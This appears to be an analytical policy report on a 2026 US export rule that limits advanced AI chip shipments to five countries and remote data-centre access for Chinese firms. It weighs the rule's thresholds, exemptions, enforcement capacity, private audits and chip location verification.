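Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as reports on the shipments are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

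The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement still applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face limits on future chip purchases. The systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

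The third change affects foundries and packaging firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required them to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They could do so through an approved or "authorised" designer, or through an approved packaging company. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removes some of these options for chips from other designers, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

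BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule was never enforced, but it would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different countries. In the models, that resembles a check on the shared arc, which is costly to lawful trade. The November rule replaces it with checks further down the supply chain that cost lawful trade less but leave some routes unchecked.

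### How many chips is 12 million?

BIS calls a volume of computing significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, a measure from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is

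12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The threshold of 758 H100s equals about 95 standard eight-chip servers, or 330 of the newer B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan would be about 45 times the threshold. It is far stricter than Heim and Egan's proposal to identify customers who reach 10²⁶ operations. At the speed they assumed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many.

An evader could still stay below the threshold by splitting its work across sites, but this looks practical only for some uses. Renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, King's lower limit for what Chinese firms now rent, would take nearly 900 sites of 758 each. The rule also adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A large training run needs that kind of link, but a developer could run separate copies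 of a finished model at 50 unconnected sites, using almost 38,000 H100-equivalents without crossing the threshold at any of them.

The wording leaves a second possible way to avoid the limit by splitting up computing, because BIS refers in one place to computing for "companies" and in another to computing for "an entity". If the limit applies to each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre without a licence being needed. If it applies to all customers together, the data centre would need one. BIS could settle this in the final version.

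Such a low threshold will be difficult to enforce from outside. Satellites can reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 13 times the threshold, so BIS will depend on operators' own records, which may not identify the real user. In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), an industry source points out that a customer could rent a cluster in Thailand and pass the capacity on to a restricted company.

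### Which arcs does the rule check?

The next table shows where each part of the rule falls on the example network. The last two columns are inferences from the models, and it is too early to know whether they are right.

| Part of the rule | Arcs it checks | Where traffic might go next | Data that would test this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for five countries | Server maker → reseller; server maker → cloud operator | Unlisted countries; buyers with an American parent | Chip exports each month, by country and type of buyer |
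| Limit on access through data centres | Cloud operator → restricted user | Small unlinked sites; data centres in the United States; smuggled chips | Rental prices by region; audits of who uses rented chips |
| Fewer ways to clear a chip at the foundry | Chip source → front company | Designers registered in countries the change does not affect | New foundry customers by country; dies found inside Chinese processors |

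The rule puts at least one check on every route, as does the cost model's best plan for an inspector with three units to spend. But the rule puts two on the cloud route and only one on the reseller route. With the invented costs, the evader would pay 16 to go through the cloud operator, 13 through the front company and 10 through the reseller. Moving one of the cloud checks to the reseller's deliveries would raise the cost of the cheapest route from 10 to 12. Keeping both cloud checks and adding one on those deliveries would raise it to 13. On this reading, the most useful next check is one that shows whether a server is still where the buyer said it would be.

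The five-country list fits the known smuggling cases well. The buyers in the two largest, Company-1 and Megaspeed, operated from Southeast Asia, and the Houston group's chips passed through Singapore and Malaysia. A licence application would have given BIS a reason to ask why Company-1 was ordering more servers than it could house. But the list may fit these cases so well because they are the ones officials knew about.

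Smugglers can also read the list of covered countries and route chips through others. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) describes a reported draft that also covered Norway and South Africa, which the final rule leaves out. If chip exports to either country rose sharply in 2027 without a matching rise in data centre construction, that would suggest smugglers had moved their routes there.

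How much this matters depends on how fast BIS adds countries. Suppose smugglers need three months to set up a new route, as traders did after the sanctions on Russia, and BIS closes each route nine months after it closed the last. Smugglers would then have an open route two-thirds of the time. If BIS took four months, that would fall to a quarter of the time. The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries could therefore matter more than the first list, but only if somebody watches the export data closely enough to know when to use that power.

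### What do the exemptions leave open?

An American parent company is a reasonable sign of lower risk, because US authorities can search its offices and prosecute its managers, but Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American companies. A smuggler could register a firm in Florida, have it open a subsidiary in Johor, and ask a supplier to treat the subsidiary as exempt. Whether this works depends on how exporters confirm that a headquarters is real. BIS could help find out by checking the monthly reports for parent companies that are only a few months old or have no other business.

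The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia that rents more than 758 H100s to a Chinese customer still falls under the data centre rule. Inside the United States, though, there is no export to license, so the gap Tan described seems to remain.

The exemption for recommendation systems may be harder to police, because the same chips can train a language model. ByteDance, one of the largest renters, runs one of the world's biggest recommendation systems. If a company rented 100,000 H100-equivalents for recommendations and used a tenth of them for something else, those chips alone would be 13 times the threshold. Operators can sometimes distinguish training from ordinary use by the traffic between chips, but recommendation systems also need training. An auditor would therefore have to look at what software was running, which customers will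 resist.

The 90-day period for existing customers also leaves time for one more large run. By the earlier calculation, Tencent's cluster could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 77 days, so a run that began on 19 November could finish before the deadline. The threat to restrict future purchases matters most to an operator that plans to grow, and it may not deter one that already has all the chips it needs and several years of Chinese contracts ahead of it.

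### What has happened so far?

The first market reports suggest that the rule is having an effect. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chips has dropped and that Asian operators are trying to sell capacity to American customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

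These figures show that operators lost business, but not whether Chinese developers lost compute. Rental prices by region would help to show whether they did. If Chinese customers moved to data centres in the United States, prices there should rise as prices in Asia fall. If they stopped renting altogether, prices should weaken in both places, though a slowdown in AI demand for other reasons would have the same effect.

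SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models in China and run them abroad. The training chips would have to come from smugglers, domestic makers or licensed imports, so training would be displaced from the cloud route to these other routes. Smugglers may be able to supply some of the chips. SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 1.5 gigawatts is 750,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents, somewhat above Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025.

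BIS has started to remove nodes as well as check arcs. On 24 November, it put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). Malaysia then told its data centres not to host or serve them. A listing is quick and cheap, but it works only until the same people open another company.

### How much can BIS inspect?

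The value of a licence depends on the evidence behind it, and the rule gives BIS, a small agency, five more countries to cover. BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, more than double that amount, but new inspectors take time to hire and train. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS have pointed out that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

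Malaysia alone has 117 data centres, according to Mustaffa. If BIS could inspect one a month, chosen at random with equal odds, each would face about a 10% chance of a visit in a year. Under the earlier deterrence formula, the penalty needed to deter a violation would be almost nine times what the operator gained from it, even if every inspection succeeded. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transactions. That is enough only if the operator's profit is less than about 23% of that value and BIS imposes the maximum.

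BIS can do better by favouring some sites over others. Many data centres hold no advanced AI chips, and Chinese demand may be concentrated in a few of the rest. According to 황, the Singaporean operator DayOne, which is expanding in Johor, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. Inspecting that account would cover most of the company's business.

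The rule also transfers much of the checking to private firms. Data centres, foundries and exporters have to investigate their customers' ownership at their own expense. Nvidia had already begun something similar. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. That limit is looser than the new federal threshold. If revenue were proportional to chips, a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the threshold.

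### Could private auditors fill the gap?

Independent auditors could inspect many more sites than BIS can. A levy of $10 a chip on 5 million chips would pay for 1,000 audits at $50,000 each and add about 0.03% to the price of a $30,000 chip. (These figures are invented.)

An auditor who works for the seller has less reason to open the boxes and may prefer not to find anything, because finding a diversion would lose the seller a large customer. Super Micro's own compliance team allegedly mistook dummy servers for real ones at Company-1, and William's order passed the inspection that Nvidia required. Neither case shows that the inspectors were dishonest.

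BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, paying them from the levy and repeating some of their inspections. Suppose an auditor could earn $200,000 by overlooking a diversion, and would lose that money and another $1 million in future work if BIS found out. Overlooking it would stop being worthwhile once BIS repeated more than

200,000 / (200,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 17%

of the audits. An agency that could make 100 visits a year could then supervise almost 600 private audits instead of relying on its own 100. The calculation assumes that the second inspection finds what the first one missed. If the evader can fool both teams, BIS has merely paid for more visits.

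### What would location verification add?

The Chip Security Act would put a check on the chips themselves. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it shouldn't be.

The most discussed method is to send the chip a message and time its reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sends the message, the chip can be no further away than

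300t / 2 = 150t kilometres.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Signals travel through cables at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight path, so operators would need servers fairly close to the data centres.

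The main benefit for BIS would be knowing where to send its inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's AI compute, so an inspector who tested chips at random would find a diverted one about 3% of the time. Suppose every diverted chip failed to respond properly, as did 2% of the others because they were switched off, broken or behind a firewall. Out of 1,000 chips, 30 diverted chips and about 19 others would fail. An inspector who followed up only the failures would find a diverted chip 61% of the time, about 20 times as often as by testing at random.

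Earlier discovery would also reduce the loss. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. If it had diverted all of them at a steady rate, and the seller had stopped deliveries after two months of missing replies, the loss would have been about $210 million. Earlier inspections could in principle have done the same, but a team that counts boxes can mistake a dummy for a server, even though the dummy cannot answer with a chip's cryptographic key.

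An evader could still try to extract the keys and have another machine in the right place answer with them. At black-market prices of 1.5 to 2 times the normal $30,000, a smuggler earns $15,000 to $30,000 a chip before other costs, so extracting a key would have to cost at least that much to remove the profit. At the five- or six-fold prices Ferreira reported, it would have to cost $120,000 or more. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of such an attack on a current Nvidia chip, and it is probably the most useful number an agency could pay researchers to find.

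Critics also object that some data centres keep their chips off the internet for good security reasons. Those chips could reply through a single approved connection, or their owners could accept more physical inspections. Nvidia has opposed building back doors or remote "kill switches" into chips, because hackers could use them. A timed reply needs neither, but it does need trusted software on the chip, and a foreign customer may doubt that the software does only what the US government says it does.

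Location verification would not help against remote access, because a chip in Johor that a Chinese laboratory uses from Beijing is where it should be. It would be useful on the reseller route and on the arc seen in the earlier cases, where a cloud operator ships its servers onward.

If "periodic" means on fixed dates, the bill's audits are a weaker idea, because unpredictable visits worked much better in Chile. A buyer who knows that the auditor comes every December can have the stickers ready in November. But "periodic" could also mean only that audits must recur, which would let BIS keep the dates secret. Timing matters less for automatic messages, because a server can send them every day at almost no extra cost. For visits, Congress could set the average number per year and have the dates chosen at random.

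The Nation Thailand carried a report in August 2025 that US authorities had placed hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Unlike timed messages, these trackers work in transit, but smugglers who know about them can search the packaging.

### What do the industry and trading partners object to?

Countries that built data centres for customers the United States has now restricted bear the heaviest costs. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers said about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity operators in Southeast Asia have signed for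 might never be built.

Some of this is intended, since the source also said that operators may have reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. But lenders can't always tell which projects are affected, and an honest operator may lose its loan while it waits for an answer. Malaysia has asked Washington to explain the licensing terms and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Clearer guidance would take BIS little effort and would reduce the harm to lawful trade without opening a route around the controls.

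Thai operators have a different complaint. The Nation Thailand's industry source expects the American exemption to help Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can get chips faster than their local competitors, and thinks Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may switch to Chinese chips. The best defence of the exemption is that US authorities have more power over American firms. The same argument would justify exempting a Thai company that agreed to the same monthly reports and to unannounced inspections. Unlike the present exemption, which is based on nationality, this one would reward operators for accepting checks.

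Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of the rule's claims about past data centre deals "contestable", and operators could cite BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 to argue that they did nothing wrong. A court case could delay enforcement against the large contracts that matter most. BIS may also find the rule harder to interpret and enforce because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

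BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. In the models, this threat gives the host government a reason to become a second inspector, one with the legal power to enter any site in its territory. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centre operators should comply with the American rules. A few days earlier, he had said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysian inspectors could visit all 117 sites far more often than BIS could, but this would help only if they shared their findings and the data centres' economic importance did not discourage them from looking.
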